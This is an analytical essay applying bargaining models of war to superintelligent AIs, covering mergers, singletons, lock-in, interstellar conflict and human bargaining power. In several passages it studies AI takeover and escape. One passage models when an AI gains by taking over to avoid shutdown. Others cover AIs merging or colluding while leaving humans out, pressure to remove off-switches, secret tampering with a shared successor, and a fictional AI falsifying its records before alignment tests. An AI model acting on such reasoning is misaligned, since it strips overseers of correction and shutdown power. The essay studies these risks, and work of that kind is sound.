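Suppose two AIs dispute the resources of the solar system. A would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 of the total by fighting. A can therefore expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, and B can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than war.

The width of this range depends only on how much damage war would do to each side. A stronger AI gets a larger share, but its strength alone gives the two no reason to fight. War is more likely when it would do less damage, because the range is narrower. If a cyberwar would do only 0.01 of damage to each side, A's share would have to be between 0.69 and 0.71, and a small misjudgment by either side could make agreement impossible.

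### How a deal can fail

The two AIs may disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has an 80% chance, each demands at least 0.7, and no split can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and proving its strength might weaken it. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War. In 1903 Russia rejected a series of Japanese offers because it thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan knew it was stronger than Russia thought, but explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan. An AI that has found a flaw in its rival's software has the same problem, because the rival will fix the flaw once it learns of it.

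AIs might get around this by giving their secrets to a simple program that both have checked. The program would report each side's chance of winning and erase everything else. But better information doesn't always prevent war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) points out that Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain. Two AIs that learned each other's goals might discover that no deal would hold.

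Some prizes are hard to divide, such as a throne or the only factory that makes a vital chip. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars, because the sides can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. A lottery that gave A a 70% chance of the factory would be better for both AIs than a war with the same odds. But if B lost the draw, it would have nothing, while fighting would still be worth 0.2 to it. Powell therefore argues that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem, since a fair deal exists but nothing makes the loser keep it.

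A coming shift in power creates the same problem. Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, but in a year A will have a 90% chance of winning a war. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4. If it waits, war will be worth nothing to it, and A will be able to take almost everything without a fight. A permanent equal split would give each side 0.5, more than either can expect from fighting now. A might sincerely offer this, but in a year it would have no reason to keep its word. Fearon explains that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack.

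A could reassure B by handing over some of its new chips. But concessions can shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to demand more. Fearon thinks this problem leads to war only if the smallest possible concession changes the odds of winning a lot. AIs could exchange chips a few at a time, checking at each step that the other had kept its side of the deal. A training method that doubles an AI's capability would be much harder to trade safely, because nobody can hand over half of it or take it back.

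An advantage from striking first can also make every split unstable. If A's chance of winning is 85% when it attacks first and 55% when B does, A needs a share of at least 75% to hold back and B needs at least 35%. Those shares add up to 110%, so no split can satisfy both. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but, without a sheriff, can't trust each other not to shoot first.

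Even a lasting peace may use up more resources than a war. If A and B split everything 70–30 but each must use 15% of the total to guard against the other, A keeps 55% and B keeps 15%. Both would do better by fighting if the winner no longer needed guards. Powell describes this as a separate cause of war, in which eliminating a threat takes fewer resources than deterring it forever.

An outside enforcer could punish a first strike, hold an AI to its promise after that AI became stronger, and make most of the guards unnecessary. Countries have never had an enforcer strong enough to do this to a great power, but AIs might be able to build one.

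### One agent with two goals

*trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares AIs to companies, which can cooperate by trading or by merging. Companies that merge no longer have to bargain and enforce contracts with each other, but their managers and employees still have their own aims. AIs might avoid that drawback by building a third AI whose only aim is a compromise between their goals, then giving it everything they know and own. Each would need to check the new AI only once, during construction. Dai suggests that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton for this reason.

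The merged agent would maximize a weighted sum of the two goals:

*U* = *w*A × *U*A + *w*B × *U*B

The weights would depend on bargaining power. In the first example, A would refuse any merger it expected to be worth less than 0.6 to A, and B would refuse any it expected to be worth less than 0.2 to B.

But a weight of 0.7 doesn't necessarily give A 70% of the resources. Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants staples, and a kilogram of steel makes a thousand of either. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, each kilogram scores 700 as paperclips and 300 as staples, so the merged agent makes only paperclips. B gets nothing and would have done better by fighting.

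In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) recognizes this kind of difficulty and suggests slightly changing the parties' goals so that the agent can aim for a particular compromise. For example, the agent could maximize 0.7 times the logarithm of the number of paperclips plus 0.3 times the logarithm of the number of staples. Each additional paperclip would then count for less than the one before, and the agent would use exactly 70% of the steel for paperclips. The AIs could also keep the original sum and draw lots for the weights before merging.

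### Betting on who is right

Critch's main result concerns two parties that have different beliefs about the world as well as different goals. He studied policies that can't be improved for one party without becoming worse for the other, where each party judges by its own beliefs. He proved that a machine following such a policy must keep changing how much weight it gives each party's goals. After each observation, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to the observation, so the party that predicts better gains influence over what the machine does.

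In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob thinks the reverse. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. This policy is in effect a bet that both expect to win. Critch shows that every robot with fixed weights is worse than this policy for at least one of them.

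Over time, such bets can nearly eliminate one party's goal. If two AIs, A and B, start with equal weights and then see ten events, each of which A thought 60% likely and B thought 50% likely, A's weight rises to 86%. After a hundred such events, B's weight is about one in 80 million. B agreed to the arrangement because it expected to be right, but it would now want to cancel it, so the merged agent has to be strong enough to stop B.

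Superintelligences might have few disagreements to bet on. Fearon cites the economist John Harsanyi's argument that rational agents with the same information should reach the same probabilities. If two AIs shared everything they knew and then agreed on the probabilities, the weights would never change. Critch also assumes that each party already knows what the other believes, and doesn't settle how to get them to report their beliefs and goals honestly. An AI could get a larger weight by exaggerating how well it would do without a merger, so bluffing could spoil a merger as it spoils ordinary deals.

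### What a merger needs

A merger seems to require three things, all of them doubtful: that each AI can learn what the other wants, that they can jointly build a successor with the agreed goal, and that neither can secretly tamper with the successor's hardware.

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that AIs may not have explicit goals that can be combined. It compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by reading each other's brain scans. An AI might also refuse to show its code because a rival could search the code for weaknesses. Dai's proposal avoids part of this problem, because the AIs inspect only the new agent and can design it to be easy to check. They would still have to describe their own goals well enough to write them into the new agent.

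A single AI already has trouble being sure that a smarter successor will share its goals. Building a successor together could be harder, because one of the builders may be trying to cheat. If A understands AI design better than B, it might hide a preference for paperclips where B won't find it. The partners could instead keep their own goals and property, and build a simple enforcer that only counts chips and destroys unauthorized data centers. That would be easier to check, but an enforcer simple enough for both to trust might not be clever enough to control a superintelligence.

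The hardware is hard to trust because whoever makes it could tamper with it. Suppose the new agent will run on a million chips and B checks a thousand at random. B has a 63% chance of finding at least one bad chip if A has tampered with a thousand, but only a 0.1% chance if A needs to tamper with just one. The AIs could build a new factory together and watch each other at every step, but they would also have to build the factory's tools or trust whoever made them.

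Two superintelligences that merge by building a new agent could limit the damage from cheating by transferring their resources to it gradually. Each might give the agent 1% of its chips and weapons, check how the agent used them, and then give it another 1%. Neither could gain much by cheating at an early step. The danger grows as the new agent approaches the point where it can defeat both of its makers. They could not correct a flaw that appeared only after that point.

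A merger can be worth some risk of being cheated if its expected payoff is still higher than that of war. In the first example, A expects 0.6 from fighting and would get 0.7 from a fair merger. If being cheated would leave A with nothing, it should still merge as long as the risk is below 14%. B, which would get 0.3 instead of 0.2, could accept a risk of up to 33%. But if war would reduce each side's payoff by only 0.01, A's limit falls to 1.4%. AIs are therefore most likely to merge when a war between them would be very destructive.

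### When a settlement is a singleton

Whether a settlement is a singleton in Bostrom's sense depends mainly on whether anyone could break it and survive. Assuming that no outsider is strong enough to interfere, the answers are:

| Settlement | Who could break it? | Is it a singleton? |
|---|---|---|
| A truce in which each AI keeps its own weapons | Either side | No |
| A treaty with inspectors who can only report cheating | Any party | No |
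| Ten equal AIs that promise to attack any violator | Perhaps six of them together | Only if no such group can form |
| An enforcer that any party can switch off | Any party | No |
| An enforcer that the parties can switch off only by unanimous vote | No party without all the others | Yes, with the parties and the enforcer acting as one agency |
| A merged agent that owns everything | Nobody | Yes |

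A truce may last for centuries without becoming a singleton. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war for more than forty years, but either could have started one at any time. A promise among ten AIs to punish violators is closer to Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, but it fails if six members can secretly agree to divide up the property of the other four.

The parties to a singleton can still have different goals and occupy separate regions, as three AIs do in the fictional settlement that divides space 50/25/25. The settlement's enforcer, Consensus-1, is a singleton if it can stop any of them from taking more and could also redraw the borders or tax them. News of a violation could take years to cross space, so a copy of Consensus-1 would probably have to travel with every ship.

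If only some of the AIs merge, power may shift again. Two AIs that combine against a third will soon be stronger than it is, so the third has a reason to attack before they finish or to demand a place in the merger. Dai also considers minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal. They might need a trusted third party to check that everyone had done it. The process could then stop with two large groups, because no third party would be left to check them.

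### Why humans might be left out

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's bargaining model of war to a conflict between people and AIs with roughly human-level power. He expects the usual causes of war to be especially strong in this case. Nobody can work out an AI's chance of winning a war from its benchmark scores, and people and AIs have never fought one. Officials who think of AIs as obedient tools may also be certain of victory and see no reason to bargain. Because AIs keep improving, people can't count on an AI to keep a bargain when it could easily get better terms a year later. The two sides would also likely negotiate over whether people can switch an AI off and whether it may improve itself, and an agreement on either would shift power between them.

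A war with AIs might also be hard to limit. Human armies often stop at a border or spare civilians because the enemy has borders and civilians too. An AI may have neither, and its data centers may be in the middle of human cities. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits its attacks, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each should therefore limit its attacks only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

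He suggests measuring AI capabilities better, slowing their growth, and giving AIs property rights so that they gain more from trade. People could even give them a territory, such as Antarctica, to create a border that both sides recognize. By his own analysis, though, giving AIs property and territory could be risky, because it would make them more powerful and therefore make later promises harder to trust.

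Goldstein excludes AIs that are vastly stronger than people, on the grounds that they wouldn't negotiate with us, just as people don't negotiate with the ants whose hills they step on. Fearon's formula shows why. If an AI has a 99.99% chance of winning a war and would lose 0.01% of the total by fighting, it would offer people at most 0.02%. That share of the solar system would be enough for everyone to live in luxury, but it would shrink if the AI's odds improved or it stood to lose less by fighting.

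Laws might not protect people either. Robin Hanson has argued that if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property, people could live comfortably on their savings. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* replies that AIs that can merge won't need laws for this. But if AIs can't verify a merged agent, they may need courts and contracts after all, though they could still write laws that ignore people.

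The same essay warns that an AI that people can switch off may be unable to merge with one they can't, because the other AI would be reluctant to put its goals into an agent that humans could shut down. Companies might then feel pressure to remove the off-switch so their AI could take part in deals.

### What people could offer

People have the most to offer while AIs still depend on them. They run the power stations and chip factories, and they can help one AI against another. If two AIs, A and B, are evenly matched and human support would raise A's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, that support is worth up to a tenth of everything the winner would gain. B would also have reason to bid for it.

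People could also promise not to shut an AI down. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns the same reward in every period and values each period 1% less than the one before. If the AI faces a 1% risk of shutdown per period, it does better by taking over unless it would lose more than about 49 periods' reward in doing so. With a 0.1% risk, the limit falls to about 8 periods' reward, and with no risk the AI has no reason to take over. The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the AI gains nothing from it except safety from shutdown. An AI that also wanted people's land would be harder to satisfy, and by promising not to shut it down, people would have given up their main defense against it.

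People would usually have to deliver what they offer before the AI gave them anything in return. Once A had won with their help, it would be the stronger party and could keep everything. People would therefore need to get their terms built into the enforcer while the AIs still needed their help. An aligned AI could negotiate for them and inspect the enforcer's design, as Elara-3 does in the 50/25/25 settlement. Without one, they would have to rely on the word of the AIs that built the enforcer, as both governments do in *AI 2027* when they accept Consensus-1.

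## Single-agent and many-agent outcomes compared

Once superintelligences have fought or bargained, either one agent rules or several do. People could thrive or die out in either case, since one ruler might be kind and several might be indifferent. But the number of rulers affects how many chances people get and how long the result is likely to last.

### One set of goals or many

Under a singleton, the outcome depends on what one agent wants. Someone who owned a tenth of the world's factories before the takeover would keep them only if the singleton let him. People who buy shares in AI companies to secure a place in the future are therefore betting that no singleton will form, or that one that forms will respect property.

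With several AIs, no single set of goals decides everything. People could live well on what they own if the AIs kept honoring human property, perhaps because they used the same laws to trade with each other. People could also lose their land to companies that grow faster, or die in a war between AIs that had no particular wish to harm them.

Suppose each AI has a 30% chance of caring about people. Under a singleton, people have a 30% chance of doing very well and a 70% chance of living or dying under an indifferent ruler. If there are ten equally strong AIs with independent chances, three will care on average, and the chance that none does is only 3%. People would probably get a share of the future rather than a 30% chance of getting all of it.

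But all ten AIs would start on Earth. If the seven indifferent ones built enough factories to overheat it, the other three couldn't keep it cool alone. They would have to offer the others something to stop, or threaten them. And if similar training gave all ten the same flaw, people would face the same gamble as under a singleton.

### What one ruler could prevent

Bostrom's case for a good singleton is that independent powers create problems for each other that none can solve alone. One is an arms race, which wastes resources even if nobody fights.

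Another problem is a race to settle space. Bostrom cites a model by Robin Hanson in which competing colonists burn up the resources they are racing to reach. A colony that uses its star carefully falls behind one that uses almost everything to launch the next wave of ships. After many rounds, the colonists at the front are those who wasted the most. *Against the Empire* (2008) also predicts that expansionist civilizations will leave a largely exhausted region behind them. A singleton could remove the reason to hurry by assigning each colony a territory.

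A singleton could also control evolutionary pressure. If nobody is in charge, whatever makes the most copies of itself spreads, even if everyone would prefer something else. A singleton could tax copying or support kinds of life that would otherwise lose out. Bostrom adds that a singleton created in advance could share the gains from new technology more equally than the winner of a race would. But governments would have to agree to create it before anyone had won, and in the takeover account they don't.

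A misaligned singleton would enjoy most of the same benefits. It would devote fewer resources to weapons and use its stars carefully, leaving it with more of whatever it values, such as paperclips.

A bad singleton would ruin the whole civilization. More than two and a half million people left East Germany for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, but under a bad singleton they would have had nowhere to go. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce this danger by keeping many different societies within it, though this would help only if the singleton was willing to learn from them.

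Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the very distant future, points out that moral progress often depends on open debate. A world dictator would never have to listen to an opposing argument, so even an AI that did exactly what the dictator wanted could preserve the dictator's mistakes.

### Repeated attempts and competition

Millidge's main argument for having many AIs is that people would get more than one attempt at alignment. People have to align the first superintelligence correctly the first time if it can take over the world, but if it can't, they can study what went wrong and do better with the next one. Millidge thinks researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4, a language model from 2023, if they had never seen anything like it. After a few years of practice on earlier models, researchers had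 methods that worked fairly well.

Suppose the first attempt has a 20% chance of success, and each failure teaches people enough to raise the next attempt's chance by ten percentage points. If the first AI becomes a singleton, the chance stays at 20%. With five attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 93%. But if one failure in ten is a catastrophe that prevents further attempts, the chance falls to 79%. If half of all failures are that bad, it falls to 40%.

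How bad a failure is depends on whether attack or defense is easier. Millidge compares misaligned AIs to criminals, whom a mostly honest society can keep under control. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives reasons to doubt this comparison for biological weapons and infrastructure. An engineered virus can spread much faster than anyone can develop a cure, and many old viruses still have none. Hackers attacking power grids have a similar advantage. One misaligned AI might therefore kill a great many people even if most other AIs tried to stop it.

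Competition might also shrink the share of resources that aligned AIs control. Suppose an aligned AI spends a tenth of its income on people and grows by 9% a year, while an AI that is indifferent to people starts at the same size, reinvests everything and grows by 10%. The aligned AI controls 29% of their combined resources after a century and 1% after five centuries.

This example works only because helping people takes a lot of resources. If Christiano is right that sparing people would take at most a billionth of an AI's resources, an AI that did only that would still have almost exactly half after thousands of years. It could also grow at full speed first and be more generous later. Competition is a greater threat to the parts of alignment that require large sacrifices in resources or capability. In the AI Futures Project's story, for example, Elaris falls behind because it keeps its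 AI's reasoning readable.

AIs that learn from each other could drift away from human values even without such pressure. This drift could do harm without favoring any particular goal, because most random changes to a well-aligned AI would make it worse for people. Repeated attempts therefore help most if people can keep correcting the AIs after the first success.

### Defenses that protect everyone

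Good security stops both aligned and misaligned AIs from taking over, so precautions against a misaligned singleton make it more likely that several AIs survive. Millidge notes that this could be the more dangerous outcome.

Suppose the first superintelligence would become a singleton without strong defenses, with a 30% chance of being aligned, while with strong defenses several AIs would survive and people would have a 50% chance of doing well. The defenses would then be worth having, but they would do more harm than good if the first superintelligence had a 70% chance of being aligned. Nobody can measure either probability yet, and each company is likely to overestimate how well it has aligned its own AI.

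People could avoid part of this trade-off by giving access to an AI they trust. A court could order a company to open its data center to an aligned AI inspector, while a misaligned AI would still have to break in. But people would need to know which AI was aligned, and in the story Agent-4 makes that difficult by tampering with its own records before the alignment tests.

### How long could one set of goals last?

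Human dictators die, and they can't be sure their heirs will share their goals. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove both limits. They call a feature of the world locked in when far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. A locked-in world could still change a lot, but only within a narrow range.

As Forethought summarizes the argument, a world ruler could preserve a constitution in four steps:

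1. Align an AI so that its goal is to enforce the constitution.
2. Give it command of the army and police, or build every military robot to obey it.
3. Store copies of it in many places.
4. Reload the original regularly to check that the AIs in office still have the same goals.

Stored copies protect against accidents. If each of eleven copies has an independent 1% chance of containing a particular error, the chance that most of them contain it is about one in two billion. The ruler can then restore the faulty copies from the good ones and repeat the check forever.

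The AI could use surveillance to guard against rebels, watching for anyone who tried to build robots that didn't obey the constitution. It might eventually need little surveillance, because a ruler who could design the next generation could make sure its members liked the regime. Forethought imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality, then filling the government, the army and the police with copies of it.

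A ruler wouldn't need all these methods at the start. One who was secure for ten years could use that time to become secure for the next twenty, and then for the next forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Even if each period carried a 10% risk of losing power, the ruler would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, each twice as long as the last, or about 10,000 years in total.

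Forethought gives three reasons why societies could settle, even though history has been full of change. Rulers would no longer have to die, useful inventions would eventually run out, and a world ruler would have no foreign rivals. Forethought also compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot, but this is weaker support because it doesn't show that societies settle too.

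The four steps also assume that people can align an AI to a complicated constitution, while the takeover account assumes that they can't. A misaligned AI would be preserving its own goals, so it wouldn't have to write them down, but it would still have to prevent drift among its copies.

Even a perfectly preserved AI may be unable to determine how old rules apply to new cases. If the constitution gives every person one vote and someone makes a thousand digital copies of herself, the AI would have to decide whether each copy gets a vote. New technology would keep raising questions like this, so a ruler who wanted to prevent any change in values might have to give up some technology.

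Hanson has also suggested that a world government might slowly rot. Old software and old organizations tend to become harder to change as they accumulate rules and workarounds, and younger competitors replace them. A singleton would have no competitors to replace it, so it could survive a lot of decay, though perhaps not a million years of it.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions whether an AI with a single fixed goal would do so well. It argues that people's many inconsistent values help them adapt to situations that no amount of intelligence could have predicted, while an AI obsessed with paperclips would stay in a very small niche. This may be a good reason to expect such an AI to lose to more flexible rivals, but it applies less to an AI that has already won. A singleton could try many approaches without valuing any of them for its own sake, and Bostrom thought it might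 increase its internal diversity if that served its goals.

### What could end a singleton

Some threats might destroy every possible agent, whatever it did. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) gives the end of the universe as the most likely example. The universe may run out of usable energy, so that nothing can process information, or it may collapse or tear itself apart. Natural vacuum decay could also create a bubble that expands at the speed of light and destroys everything inside it. If even one such threat exists, nothing can literally meet Bostrom's definition.

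For people living under a singleton, this makes almost no difference. Stars will probably shine for trillions of years, and these disasters would kill the singleton's subjects too.

Aliens could be a more practical threat. Forethought guesses that if all life on Earth died out, aliens would have around a 50% chance of eventually settling our part of the universe. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on deterrence between civilizations, assumes that no defense is certain to work every time. It also notes that scattered habitats could survive a surprise attack, and that neither side could check the other's promises without a visit. A singleton that met a capable alien civilization therefore couldn't be sure of destroying it or of living in peace with it.

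The singleton's own settlements might also break away. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) asks whether any political union could work between stars, or whether anarchy is inevitable without faster-than-light communication. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so the singleton would have to rely on loyal copies that traveled with the settlers. If it had 100,000 settlements, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of ever breaking away, the chance that at least one did would be about 10%.

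### Why a distant colony is hard to conquer

A breakaway settlement would matter less if the singleton could easily reconquer it. The podcast host Rob Wiblin explains an analysis by Millidge that suggests it couldn't. The analysis considers two neighboring galaxies, each home to a civilization that uses the energy of all its stars and has invented everything that known physics allows. The attacker has three kinds of weapon:

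| Weapon | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | Arrives without warning | Can't change direction after firing |
| Very fast missile | Can steer toward its target | The defender can see it and push it off course |
| Invasion fleet | Could take territory | Has to slow down, which takes fuel and makes it visible |

A galaxy's worth of lasers firing together could deliver enough energy to blow Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But attackers in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, would see where a target had been 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could hit a planet on a predictable orbit, but not a habitat that kept changing course at random. Millidge argues that attacking defenders spread across billions of such habitats would be largely futile.

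A missile traveling at 90% of the speed of light would arrive nearly 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defenders could use lasers to blind its sensors or push it slightly sideways. Deflecting it would take far less energy than launching it.

*Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes the argument in Millidge's essay that an invasion fleet must carry all its braking fuel, because it can't rely on finding equipment at its destination to slow it down. If stopping each ton of cargo takes nine tons of fuel, the attacker has to get ten tons up to speed. A ship that used its own engines to reach that speed would need to weigh 100 tons at launch for each ton of cargo.

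If this analysis is right, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would make more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading a neighboring one.

The argument is much weaker for young colonies and short distances. A missile traveling at the same speed would give a colony at the nearest star beyond the Sun less than six months' warning. A colony on a single planet also couldn't dodge it. Inside the solar system, where there is little to hide behind and most bases follow predictable orbits, the attacker may even have the advantage. The analysis also excludes weapons that depend on undiscovered physics, though a superintelligence might discover such physics.

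### Control of the first launches

If nobody can conquer a well-established distant settlement, the first interstellar launches could decide who owns most of the universe. Millidge regards these launches as a second point, after the creation of superintelligence, at which one agent could gain almost everything. Several AIs might share Earth in peace, but if only one could send self-copying probes to other stars, the rest would get a tiny fraction of the available resources.

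The launches would take little energy. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send a small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it. Stopping everyone else from launching would be harder. Millidge thinks it could take thousands or even millions of years for a colony in a distant galaxy to become safe from latecomers, so the leader would have to maintain its ban for that long.

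A leader might first gain the necessary power by capturing the Sun's energy. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that one actor could win control of the future on Earth, in the solar system or in the galaxy, and that the contest will probably end before the galactic stage. In the solar system, the contest would be over a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar panels orbiting the Sun. The panels would power mines and factories in space, which would build more panels. A thousandth of the Sun's light would provide about 20 billion times the power humanity uses today.

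This kind of growth favors whoever starts first. In the essay's example, the first actor's panels cover about 80 times their original area after four years. A rival that started then would have to invest $40 billion to match the first actor's original $500 million. The leader could also build closer to the Sun and shade its rivals' panels. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that resources on this scale could let one country or company dominate the others without military action, and suggests restricting such resource grabs.

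One commenter on *3 stages of competition* objected that no serious competitor would wait, because the same self-copying factories would work on Earth and everyone who had them would start growing at once. At the essay's rate of growth, a one-year head start would give the leader three times as many panels, so rivals would have strong reason not to allow it. Another commenter compared today's space industry to a medieval blacksmith trying to match a modern battery factory, and doubted that anyone could close that gap in secret.

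A superintelligence could probably close the gap much faster than people could. But if it was already far ahead of everyone on Earth, it might not need the Sun's energy to win. Control of early launches matters most if AIs are so evenly matched on Earth that none can defeat the others.

### What could end a balance of power

An order with several rulers could also become permanent. If defense stays easier than attack even after everyone has the best possible technology, no ruler can take another's territory, and the original division of the stars may last indefinitely. How the AIs divided them, whether by auction, by treaty or on a first-come basis, would then matter a great deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that advanced AI could enforce agreements forever, even if both sides came to regret them.

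Before then, a new weapon could end the balance of power. The land walls of Constantinople kept out attackers for a thousand years, until Ottoman cannon breached them in 1453. Among superintelligences, a similar change might take only days. The balance could also end if one AI outgrew the rest, or if they all agreed to merge.

The prospect of a decisive advantage could also start a war, because rivals would want to stop the leader before it gained one. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a limited attack using hackers or conventional missiles might seem less risky to a rival than permanent defeat. The rival might hold back only if it didn't understand the danger, didn't know about the project, or thought it could still win the race. The same reasoning would apply between superintelligences whenever one seemed close to a breakthrough.

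Katzke and Futerman think inspections could keep the peace without a world ruler by assuring each country that the others had stopped racing. But the inspections would have to keep working after every new invention.

A balance of power could also end in a disaster that nobody wanted. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) argues that if many independent settlements can each destroy the galaxy, one of them almost certainly will. The disaster could be a swarm of self-copying machines or vacuum decay triggered by a settlement. If a million settlements each had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it in any year, the chance of it happening within a thousand years would be 63%.

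A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* replied that some settlers would by then be flying apart at nearly the speed of light, so no single disaster could reach them all. But a vacuum decay bubble expanding at the speed of light would eventually overtake anything slower, unless it was so far away that the expansion of space kept even light from reaching it. Settlements at that distance would escape the bubble, but the galaxies left behind would still be lost.

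To prevent the disaster, settlers could bring AI monitors that stop anyone from building the most dangerous machines. All the monitors would have to enforce the same rules, and no settlement could have the power to switch them off. If the monitors could also control taxes and borders, the settlers would have created a singleton to protect themselves from each other.
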